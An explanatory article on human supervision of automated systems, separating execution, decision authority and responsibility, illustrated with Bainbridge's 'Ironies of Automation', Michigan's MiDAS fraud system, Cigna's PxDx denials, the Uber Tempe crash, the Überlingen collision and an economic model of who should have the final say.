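# Human supervision of automated systems: who decides, who executes, and whether the check works

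## Execution, decision authority and supervision explained

In human supervision of an automated system, a machine does all or part of a task while a person watches or reviews its work and has some way to change it. Pilots supervise autopilots, traders supervise programs that place orders, and radiologists check software that marks suspect regions on a scan. Programmers now supervise AI agents, which are programs that take many steps towards a goal without instructions for each one. Laws usually call this arrangement "human oversight". The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires it for systems the Act classes as high-risk.

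*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of supervision in which people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, a fixed criterion or a legal rule calls for it. Supervision must be deliberate, meaning that an organisation has assigned it to particular people and trained them. It is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. Someone who can monitor a system but has no way to intervene falls outside the definition, and being able to stop the system is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to do so.

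### The four stages of a task

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage separately, in part or in full. A thermostat does all four. A smoke detector does the first two, and whoever hears the alarm does the rest. A lift does only the last, since the passenger has already chosen the floor.

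Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested the same job at several of these settings. In their experiment, 56 engineering students looked after a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, which developed faults such as a leaking valve. One group worked by hand. A second group had an aid that named the fault, but the student planned and made the repair. For a third group, the aid also listed the necessary actions, and the student carried them out. For the last group, the aid carried out the actions too, once the student had confirmed its diagnosis and plan.

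In that last design, the machine handles execution and the person formally makes the choice. The person only has to confirm, and the value of that confirmation depends on what they looked at first. The students could check most diagnoses by opening two to four readings on the screen, but they didn't have to.

The stages also need separate permissions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. It argues that rules about which data a program may read do not govern what it may do, and that an organisation needs a further control when the program acts.

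### Acting, deciding and answering for the result

When a mechanic replaces a car's worn brakes, the mechanic handles execution, which means carrying out the action. The owner has to agree beforehand and may refuse, so the owner has decision authority, the recognised power to settle whether the action happens. But if the owner knows nothing about brakes and agrees to whatever the mechanic recommends, the mechanic has real authority, meaning effective control over what happens. Responsibility means having to account for the outcome, to the law or to an organisation. If the car fails to stop the following week, the police and the insurer will want to speak first to the owner, who was driving. A good part of the responsibility therefore falls on the owner, who understood the brakes less than the mechanic did.

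An arrangement has a mismatch when execution, decision authority and responsibility for the same action lie with different parties and nothing compensates for the split. Such splits are normal. For example, few car owners fit their own brakes. To compensate, the mechanic can show the owner the worn pad beside a new one, a second garage can inspect the car, and a guarantee can move some of the responsibility to whoever did the work.

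*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how a person with formal power can lose real authority. A subordinate proposes projects to a superior, who can always overrule the subordinate but must make an effort to learn what the projects are worth. The superior learns this with probability *E* and then chooses freely. Otherwise the superior approves the proposal, because a blind choice could turn out worse. If the subordinate has a proposal ready with probability *e*, the subordinate in effect makes a share (1 − *E*) × *e* of the decisions. For example, if the superior learns enough to judge one proposal in ten and the subordinate always has one ready, the subordinate in effect makes nine decisions in ten, even though the superior has the formal authority to overrule all of them.

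Because this superior knows so little, approving without looking is sensible. Telling the superior to be more careful will achieve little, but more time or better information might help. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates. Their reasoning about people in firms also applies to programs, which have no careers or interests of their own, because it requires only that checking takes effort, that the proposals are on average worth having, and that some of them are not what the superior would have chosen.

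Gaube and colleagues highlight the supervisor who is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the agency to do so. This arrangement creates an illusion of human control.

### Where the supervisor stands

A supervisor usually holds one of three positions, and you can quickly tell them apart by asking what happens if the supervisor does nothing.

If the machine waits for the person before acting, the person is approving each action. This is the human-in-the-loop approach, one of three named in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. It gives the supervisor a chance to prevent every mistake, but it slows down every action, including the correct ones. The check also weakens over time. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) compares a person who must approve every output to a gate, and concludes that a gate people pass through routinely provides no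 oversight.

In what the Commission calls human-on-the-loop supervision, a person watches the system, and its actions go ahead unless that person steps in. According to *Humanwashing* (2026), the label usually means that a human could intervene but does not have to. This saves a lot of time, but the supervisor has to notice a wrong action, understand it and halt it before the damage is done.

In the remaining position, the person sets the limits within which the machine may act and reviews totals afterwards, rather than following single actions. The Commission's third term, human-in-command, comes close to this; datacraft's *Human oversight*, a short practical guide, paraphrases it as overseeing the system and its implications and deciding when and how to use it. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar "systemic" layer, in which developers monitor results across many tasks and retrain or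 redesign the system. Unequal treatment of different groups may show up only at this level, since a single case rarely reveals it, but the review comes too late to prevent it in the cases already counted.

Writers use these labels loosely. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, applies "human-on-the-loop" to a supervisor of aggregate behaviour, while datacraft's definition also covers the design of the system. Readers can judge an arrangement better by asking what the person sees, when they see it and what they can still change. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes two cases where user approval is inadequate. A user who approves an agent's overall plan cannot catch an error in the details of one command. If the agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the user is notified but has no control over the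 action.

Supervisors may also want more or less control as conditions change. In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred "management by consent", under which the automation cannot act until the pilot agrees, and the reason they cited most was control. Under time pressure or a heavy workload, or when the task mattered less, their preference moved towards "management by exception", under which the automation can start actions on its own. These are stated preferences, so they do not show which strategy is safer. But a similar shift happens in practice among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent. With experience, they stop approving each step, let the agent run for long periods and interrupt when something seems unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*.

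### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

*Ironies of Automation*, a short and influential paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), describes what supervision does to the supervisor. It appeared four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in the United States, to which operator errors had contributed. Strauch (2017), in a tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, recalls that managers, designers and regulators responded by calling for human operators to be removed from such systems. Bainbridge explained why this would not solve the problem.

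Her main subject was the control room of an industrial plant. She starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. But designers make errors too, and those errors can become a major source of trouble once the plant is running. The designer also leaves the operator with every task that nobody could work out how to automate. The operator's job becomes an arbitrary collection of tasks, and little thought may have gone into supporting it.

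Operators in most automated plants have two remaining tasks: monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. A once-experienced operator who has since only monitored may control the plant like a beginner and make it oscillate around its target value. Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and they gain this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The operator also lacks a sense of what the process is currently doing. On manual plants, operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get that sense, but an alarm leaves no time for this. Because an alarm tends to come when something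 has gone wrong, taking over also requires more skill than usual from an operator whose skill has faded.

Watching is no easier, since experiments going back to 1950 had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on something for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm can do the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log is a weak remedy, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

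Bainbridge saw a further, more serious problem in what she called the "impossible task" of checking that a computer does the job well, when it was installed because it does the job better than the operator. If the computer works faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can judge only whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough for the task in the first place, it is unclear what basis the person has for deciding that they are acceptable.

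She suggested keeping the automation but having operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator where that was not feasible. She also suggested automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. If a person must check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. Training may cost the most for the automated systems that work best, whose operators rarely need to intervene.

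The paper's argument rests largely on other people's research, and experiments directly support parts of it. Strauch cites work by Wickens and Kessel, who found that people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automatic one. In the space-capsule experiment, Manzey and colleagues observed difficulty returning to manual work among students who had used the most automated aid.

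It is less certain how far the argument applies beyond control rooms. *Humanwashing* objects to the loop metaphor itself. A plant operator is in a real loop because the instruments show the effect of each action. Systems that decide on cases lack this feedback, and their users do not routinely learn how a decision turned out. If anything, Bainbridge's point about knowledge applies more strongly to an office reviewer, who may never hear of a mistake and so cannot learn from it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the argument to AI agents and contend that prolonged use erodes the abilities needed to oversee them. They describe the evidence on agents as still emerging.

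### A benefits agency and three rates

In a hypothetical public benefits agency, an automated system proposes to stop 1,000 payments each day. Fifty of those proposals are wrong because the person is still entitled to the money. Five reviewers decide on the proposals, each working seven hours a day. Together they have 2,100 minutes, or 2.1 minutes per case. A proper review, in which the reviewer opens the file and checks the grounds for the stop, takes 12 minutes. The reviewers hold the decision authority, and the system carries out the stops they confirm.

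The *catch rate* is the share of the machine's wrong actions that the supervisor stops or corrects. At the agency, it is the share of the 50 mistaken proposals that the reviewers refuse. The *false override rate* is the share of the machine's right actions that the supervisor changes. For example, a reviewer refuses a justified proposal to stop payments, and the agency keeps paying someone who no longer qualifies. The *override rate* is the share of all the machine's actions that the supervisor changes.

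The override rate is the easiest measure to obtain, because it only takes a log of refusals, but it is the least informative. A reviewer may refuse very few proposals because very few are wrong, or because the reviewer has stopped reading them. Two reviewers may also refuse the same number of proposals even though one refuses the wrong ones and the other refuses sound ones. To measure the catch rate, someone has to establish independently which proposals were wrong, which means spending the full 12 minutes on at least some of the cases.

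## Finding out who decides, who executes and who is responsible

The first step in designing or auditing a supervised system is to list every action it takes and name four parties for each: who executes it, who has the authority to decide on it, who can actually change it, and who is responsible for it. Each entry has to be a single action, such as "sends the claimant a questionnaire" or "takes money from a tax refund", because an entry like "handles benefit fraud" is too broad to match with four names.

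System logs show who executed an action. Laws, contracts and job descriptions settle who may decide on it, and often who is responsible for it. It is harder to find out who can actually change it, because organisations seldom write that down. The auditor has to watch people work and ask how long they have for a case, what they can see, whether the software accepts a refusal, and what happens to someone who refuses often. It also helps to ask for the most recent case in which the named person changed the action. If nobody can produce one, the name probably doesn't belong in the column for who can change it.

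Poland's public employment offices show that the person with formal authority to decide may not have it in practice. From 2014 to 2019, the offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person received. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a publication of the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override as obstacles to doing so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, so the managers held the real authority in those offices. TechDispatch adds that operators may hold back even without such an order, because they fear the consequences of overruling a machine that turns out to have been right.

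### Why a split creates work

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods imagined a computer consultant that asks its user for data and then offers a solution. The user is responsible for the outcome and in principle has the authority to override the machine, but in practice can only accept or reject its solution. Woods warned that this creates a "double-bind". Some users will reject everything the machine offers, perhaps by finding reasons to call it unreliable. Others will leave the decisions to it, because the consequences of wrongly overriding it would be too serious for them.

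Woods pointed out that people who refer a problem to a human specialist usually hand over authority and responsibility together. When they give it to a computer, they hand over only the problem-solving. A user could work out an independent answer and compare it with the machine's, but that means doing the job twice, and it requires expertise that the user may be losing through lack of practice. Woods quotes a complaint that a program for laying out integrated circuits tries to do the whole job itself but leaves five wires unconnected. The engineer who has to finish the layout doesn't know why the program put anything where it did, and must rethink it from the beginning.

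Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, credit Woods with identifying the mismatch and draw a further consequence from it. If one party carries out a task and another is responsible for the result, the responsible party needs information about the task, has to monitor whoever is doing it, and may have to step in. A plan that only shows who does what leaves this work out. (They use "authority" for being assigned to carry out a task, which is execution in the sense used here.)

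To measure the extra work, they simulated three aircraft arriving at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. One came from the west and two came from the east, and the two streams then merged. The two from the east were 60 seconds apart. The simulated agents were three flight crews and one air traffic controller. The researchers divided the work into eight blocks, such as speed control and management of the descent profile, and assigned each block to either the crews or the controller. They combined five ways of assigning execution, from everything with the controller to everything with the crews, with the same five ways of assigning responsibility, which gave 25 combinations. The two assignments matched completely in five combinations and differed on at least one block in the other 20. At the extreme, the crews executed all eight blocks while the controller was responsible for them, or the reverse.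 Wherever the assignments differed, the program added a monitoring action for the responsible agent each time the other agent acted.

As expected, when the crews executed more tasks, the controller had fewer to do. But once the researchers added the monitoring, an agent's total load depended more on what it was responsible for than on what it executed. A controller who hands tasks to the crews but remains responsible for them monitors those tasks instead of executing them. The load also came in bursts. In one combination, the controller's work peaked between 350 and 480 seconds into the run, and heavy monitoring occurred at three separate moments. An average over the whole run would have hidden these peaks.

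The researchers deliberately made the agents in this simulation perfect, to isolate problems in the plan itself before adding human weaknesses. The agents acted at once and without error, and the responsible agent always monitored instantly. The simulation therefore assumes that the monitoring happens and counts it, but provides no evidence that people would do it. A real controller with too much to watch will leave some of it unwatched, and the mismatch will then appear as unchecked actions instead of as workload.

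Designers tend to create such splits when they give the machine whatever it can do and think about responsibility later. Johnson's report to NASA on dividing work between pilots and flight-deck automation, *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, traces the splits to allocations that consider only the machine's capabilities. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014) treats them as one of eight measurable problems in dividing work, alongside workload and interruptions, and cautions that improving one may worsen another.

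Once a row has names in it, it can be judged by a rule from research on highly automated vehicles: nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. It is unfair to hold people responsible for something they have no authority over, and unwise to give authority to someone who cannot use it. Ability includes skill and the tools, staff and time that a task needs. The trading firm Knight Capital lacked time in 2012, when its software flooded the market with faulty orders. Someone with enough ability and authority has control only if they also notice the situation, choose a response and carry it out.

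### The benefits agency, row by row

For the hypothetical benefits agency, the completed list might look like this.

| Action | Who executes it | Who may decide it | Who can in fact change it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose that a payment stop | System | Director, who approves the rules | Software team that maintains the rules | Director |
| Confirm or refuse the proposal | Reviewer | Reviewer | Reviewer, in at most 175 cases a day | Reviewer |
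| Stop the payment | System | Reviewer | Reviewer until the overnight run, then the payments team | Reviewer |
| Notify the person | System | Director, who approves the letter | Policy team that drafts it | Director |
| Restart the payment after an objection | Payments team | Appeals officer | Appeals officer, if the person objects in time | Appeals officer |
| Recover money already paid | System | Collections manager | Nobody, once the run has begun | Collections manager |

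The reviewers have 2,100 minutes and a proper review takes 12, so they can judge 175 cases. Yet they have authority over 1,000 cases and are responsible for all of them. In the other 825, the system's proposal stands unless a reviewer overrides it on a guess. The agency can narrow this gap by sending the reviewers fewer cases or hiring more reviewers. It can also stop holding them responsible for decisions they had no time to make, though this would not help the people whose payments stop.

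The last row has a different fault. The collections manager has decision authority and responsibility but cannot stop a run that has started. Extra time would not help the manager, who needs a stop control and a reason to use it, such as a report of unresolved objections.

The software team can change the matching rules without any reviewer seeing it, and such a change can affect every case that follows. An audit that begins with the reviewers would miss this. The risk is easy to overlook because the top row looks the least alarming, since nobody loses money when the system only makes a proposal.

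### Michigan: fraud findings that nobody made

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Until August 2015, it could find a person guilty of fraud and begin collecting the money without any employee looking at the case.

The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, from a lawsuit by five claimants, describes how MiDAS handled suspected fraud. When an employer's wage records did not fit a person's claim, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic messages had 10 days to reply, and those on paper had 14. Anyone who missed the deadline received a finding of intentional fraud by default. So did anyone who picked certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also indicated that they had not intentionally given false information. The program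 followed "logic trees", fixed chains of rules, and could not establish what a person intended. It then sent notices demanding the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount. If no appeal arrived within 30 days, it sent a demand for payment, and if the person still didn't pay, it intercepted their tax refunds. After that, the agency could take money from their wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the claimants, had stopped drawing benefits in 2013 and was no longer reading the letters in her online account. An examiner opened a fraud case in 2014, the questionnaire went to that account, and she did not answer it. A year later, the agency charged her $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties.

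The court records contain most of what an auditor would need to fill in the four columns. The system's screens showed who had executed each step and marked the steps MiDAS had taken by itself with the word "batch". In the case of another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, an agency witness reviewed the file and concluded that an examiner had made the fraud findings. But each of the deciding steps was marked "batch", and they followed one another within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

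Formally, the agency's director made the decisions, and her name appeared on the questionnaires and fraud notices under the heading "authorized by". According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the director had the final say over forms and changes to the system, but said she had been unaware of any "issues" with it. An attorney who led the policy group testified that he had advised against the fraud logic trees and that his recommendations "went unheeded". The head of the unit that collected overpayments said she had no power to stop a collection. When people phoned her unit to ask about the finding itself, staff told them to hang up and call customer service.

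Agency staff chose the rules for MiDAS and a contractor programmed them, but no person decided the individual cases, and a finding of intent can hardly be made without such a decision. A consulting firm had advised the agency to have the system recommend a decision and an examiner review it. Even that design would have encouraged examiners to agree with the system, because they would have needed a manager's approval to depart from its recommendation.

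Investigators did handle some cases, so their fraud findings can be compared with those the computer made alone. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports the state's own review of 62,784 cases in which the person had not appealed. The computer alone had resolved 40,195 of them, and the reviewers reversed 85% of those fraud findings. The computer had started the other 22,589 and then referred them to an investigator, and the reviewers reversed 44% of those.

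People still cite a higher figure, 93%, from 2016, when the state had reviewed only some of the cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). A press report in the AI Incident Database puts that first batch at 22,427 automated findings. The 85% figure is better because it covers far more cases.

We cannot conclude that investigators cut the error rate in half, because nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random, and the ones that went to an investigator may have differed from the start. People whose cases were reversed may also still have owed money. The state said that in most reversals, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The system's errors were therefore mainly about intent, which it had no means of determining.

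The 44% is the more troubling result for anyone who hopes to fix such a system by adding people. Staff who made findings by hand used the same logic trees and figures as the computer. In an interim count of the cases with some staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals to the practice of spreading a person's wages evenly over a whole quarter. Someone who drew benefits for eight weeks, then found work and earned $6,500 in the last five, would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks and to have concealed it during the first eight. An examiner who accepted the averaged figure would reach the same wrong answer as the computer. To catch the error, the examiner would have needed the weekly wages and permission to disregard the rule.

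It took years to settle who was responsible. In September 2015, an official of the US Department of Labor told the agency's director that an automated system may not make fraud determinations. The agency had switched off the automated findings the month before, but the director disputed that any rule forbade them. The lawsuit to hold officials personally liable failed. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that two supervisors were immune, because the four remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money, and no earlier case had clearly established that this was insufficient. The court did not decide whether the notices were lawful.

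The state itself was in a weaker legal position. Grant Bauserman protested a $19,910 bill in time, but the agency took his tax refund anyway. It later declared its finding "null and void" and repaid him. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people in his position could sue the state for damages. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024, more than eight years after the agency had turned off the automated findings. Michigan has since prohibited fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer.

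### Cigna: denials that doctors signed

The American health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to check whether the treatment on a claim matches a diagnosis for which the company pays. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the system picked out the mismatches and that company doctors then signed the denials in batches.

The plaintiffs in a California lawsuit say that Cigna denied more than 300,000 requests this way over two months in 2022, and that its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each (Swift, 2025, *Cigna can't escape US allegations of illegal AI use*). At that rate, reviewing 300,000 requests would take 100 hours in total. The plaintiffs argue that California law requires the company to examine claims individually (Hilton, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

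If the figure is right, the doctors had the decision authority but PxDx had the real authority, because nobody can learn much about a medical claim in 1.2 seconds. TechDispatch says more generally that a process is in effect automated when a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it. A signature alone may not satisfy laws that require meaningful human involvement.

Cigna called the lawsuit "baseless". In a statement quoted in Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company said the plaintiffs seemed to assume that every claim goes through PxDx, when "only a small subset of services do". That is relevant to how many people the practice affected, but not to how long a doctor spent on the claims that did go through PxDx. A stronger defence would be that comparing two codes is so simple that a doctor has little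 to add, which may be true of many claims. But in that case the doctor's signature also adds little, and Cigna could say openly that a rule made the decision and put its effort into checking the rule and handling appeals.

An average review time can also mislead. A doctor who spends ten minutes on the common reason for a batch of 500 denials and then releases them all has spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That doctor may have checked the rule with some care, but has not looked for patients to whom it should not apply. The average alone does not show which of these checks the doctors made.

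No court has yet established the facts. According to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025), a federal judge allowed the lawsuit to proceed in March 2025 but dismissed, with permission to amend, the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits to the six named plaintiffs. In their part of the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs describe the case as a challenge to the denial of thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". One plaintiff left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two.

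According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses. The witnesses' testimony will also be used in a parallel case in Connecticut. The two sides proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the plaintiffs may represent other policyholders. The court's earlier schedule had set the trial for the end of November 2027.

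### Tempe: the operator of Uber's test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One Uber employee sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and the system, and to take over if it made a mistake.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, reconstructed the last seconds. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross the road outside a marked crossing. The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before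 the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second at this point to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and it gave the operator no warning during that second. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

Uber had also set Volvo's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. Some months earlier, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Both choices left the remaining operator with more to do. In the audit table, the row for emergency braking would have listed her name in the last column and shown very little support for her in the others.

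The operator was also inattentive. A television programme was streaming on her phone, and the investigators found that she had looked down repeatedly during the trip and raised her eyes only about a second before the impact. Her lawyers said that she had been listening to the programme, not watching it. The Board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and judged that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She had a brake pedal, a steering wheel and the authority to use them.

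The operator lacked help with the part of the job that people do badly, which was watching for hours during test drives while almost nothing happened. Bainbridge had warned 35 years earlier about this kind of watching. The Board listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against complacency as contributing causes. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but managers rarely looked at the recordings.

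In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year, a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish had already named this pattern the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone, as TechDispatch quotes her, protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator". The term fits Tempe even though the operator was at fault, because the Board found failings by several parties and only one person faced criminal charges.

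### Überlingen: two instructions and no order of precedence

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane approached each other at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Two safeguards were supposed to keep them apart. An air traffic controller in Zurich had authority to direct both aircraft, and each plane carried a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two planes come too close, their TCAS units exchange signals so that one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend.

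The controller was working two stations alone while a colleague rested, and was late to notice that the planes were on a collision course. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the same crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The controller, who could not see the TCAS instructions, repeated his own. The Russian crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended and collided. All 71 people on board died.

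Either safeguard would probably have worked alone. If both crews had followed TCAS, the Russian plane would have climbed while the DHL plane descended. If TCAS had issued no instructions, the DHL plane would have stayed level while the Russian plane descended beneath it. Both crews had the authority and ability to fly the manoeuvre, but the Russian crew had two conflicting instructions and no reliable rule for choosing between them.

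The German investigators found the rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. Some guidance prohibited pilots from manoeuvring against a TCAS instruction, while the Russian airline's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional aid. The investigators also faulted the air traffic company, Skyguide, for tolerating single-person night shifts. A Swiss court later convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others.

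The same gap can appear in an office. On Monday, a reviewer at the benefits agency may refuse to stop a payment, and on Tuesday the system may propose the same stop to another reviewer. If no rule settles whether the first refusal binds the second reviewer, the person loses the payment as soon as any reviewer approves the stop. The column for who may decide an action therefore needs either a single name or two names and a rule for which one prevails.

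International aviation rules now have such an order. A pilot who receives a TCAS instruction must follow it, even if the controller says otherwise. Once the crew reports the instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path. When the aircraft leaves its assigned course to comply, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping it clear of the other aircraft involved.

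## Choosing whether a person or the machine has the final say

The audit list shows who currently decides on each action, but whoever designs or repairs the arrangement must also settle who should decide. That choice affects how hard the person works, so giving each decision to the party that gets it right more often may not be best. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models this effect. It adapts Aghion and Tirole's model by giving the superior a machine that learns what the projects are worth at no extra cost.

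### Effort and the final say

In the model, an organisation chooses among several projects without knowing at first what each is worth. One project is best for the organisation, and another is best for the person doing the work. A lorry driver, for instance, may prefer the route through a friend's town. Some projects are so bad that doing nothing, which is worth zero, is better than choosing without information.

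The machine's capability, *E*, is the probability that it works out the value of every project. The person's effort, *e*, is the probability that the person does. The disutility of effort, *g*(*e*), rises more and more steeply. The organisation gets *B* from its own favourite project and α*B* from the person's favourite. The person gets *b* from their own favourite and β*b* from the organisation's. The parameters α and β, which lie between 0 and 1, measure how well the two sides' interests align. If α is 0.9, the organisation loses only a tenth of the value when the person's favourite is chosen over its own.

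The organisation first gives the final say to either the person or the machine. The person, who knows *E*, then decides how much effort to put in. The side without the final say passes on what it has found, and the other side chooses.

| | Person has the final say | Machine has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation's payoff | *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB* | *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* |
| Person's payoff | *eb* + (1 − *e*)*E*β*b* − *g*(*e*) | *E*β*b* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*(*e*) |
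| Person stops adding effort when | *g*′(*e*) = (1 − *E*β)*b* | *g*′(*e*) = (1 − *E*)*b* |

In the bottom row, *g*′(*e*) is the added burden of slightly more effort, and the other side of the equation is what the person gains from it. When the machine has the final say, the person's work matters only if the machine finds nothing, which happens with probability 1 − *E*. A better machine makes that rarer, so the person works less. A person with the final say has another reason to work, because they can replace the machine's choice with one they prefer. Their effort is at least as high as when the machine has the final say, but it also falls as *E* rises, and it falls faster the more the person likes what the machine would choose.

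### When a middling machine makes things worse

For example, suppose the cost of effort is *e*²/2, *b* = *B* = 1 and α = 0.9. If the machine has the final say, effort is 1 − *E* and the organisation's payoff is *E* + 0.9(1 − *E*)². If the person has the final say, the result also depends on β, which is 0.5 in this table.

| *E* | Effort, machine decides | Payoff, machine decides | Effort, person decides | Payoff, person decides |
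|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.900 | 1.00 | 0.900 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.741 | 0.85 | 0.810 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.744 | 0.70 | 0.810 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.836 | 0.60 | 0.860 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.909 | 0.55 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.000 | 0.50 | 0.950 |

With no machine, the person always finds the answer and the organisation's payoff is 0.90. With a machine that succeeds 60% of the time and has the final say, the payoff falls to 0.744. The machine settles 60% of the decisions, and the person, whose effort drops to 0.4, settles another 16%. In the remaining 24%, neither finds an answer and the organisation does nothing. The payoff is lowest, at 0.72, when the machine's success rate, *E*, is about 0.44. The organisation does better without the machine until *E* reaches about 0.89, when the payoff returns to 0.90.

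Giving the person the final say reduces the loss but doesn't remove it. At *E* = 0.6, the person settles 70% of the decisions. In another 18%, the person has found nothing and accepts the machine's recommendation, so the machine has real authority even though the person formally decides. Giving the person the final say remains the better choice until *E* reaches 0.875.

This advantage depends on the person disliking the machine's choices. If β is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the person at *E* = 0.6 works at only 0.46, and the payoff is 0.738, slightly less than if the machine decided. Someone who is content with the machine's choices has little reason to look for alternatives. (Athey and colleagues later reduce the comparison for this cost function to the condition 1 ≥ αβ, which always holds and would always favour the machine. That step turns the ratio of the two efforts upside down. The payoff equations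 give the results above.)

The example also assumes an exceptional person who never fails when working alone. If *b* is 0.5, the unaided person finds the answer only half the time and the organisation's payoff is 0.45. Giving the final say to a machine with *E* = 0.6 then raises the payoff to 0.672, and every improvement in the machine helps. With this cost function, giving a weak machine the final say does harm only if the unaided person already delivers more than half of what a perfect machine would. The warning therefore applies to organisations that put a mediocre system beside people who were already doing the job well.

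Athey and colleagues conclude from the fall in effort that an organisation may do better with a machine that is less reliable than it could be, or one biased towards choices the person dislikes, because either keeps the person working. That might suit a firm choosing among projects, but at the benefits agency a deliberately worse system would propose more wrongful stops to reviewers who are already short of time.

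### What the model leaves out

The machine in the basic model either gives the right answer or gives none. It never confidently proposes a harmful action, so the person never has to catch one. Michigan's fraud system would have had an *E* near zero on the question of intent, yet it still found people guilty. The model therefore understates the danger of a machine that is wrong without any sign of doubt, whoever has the final say.

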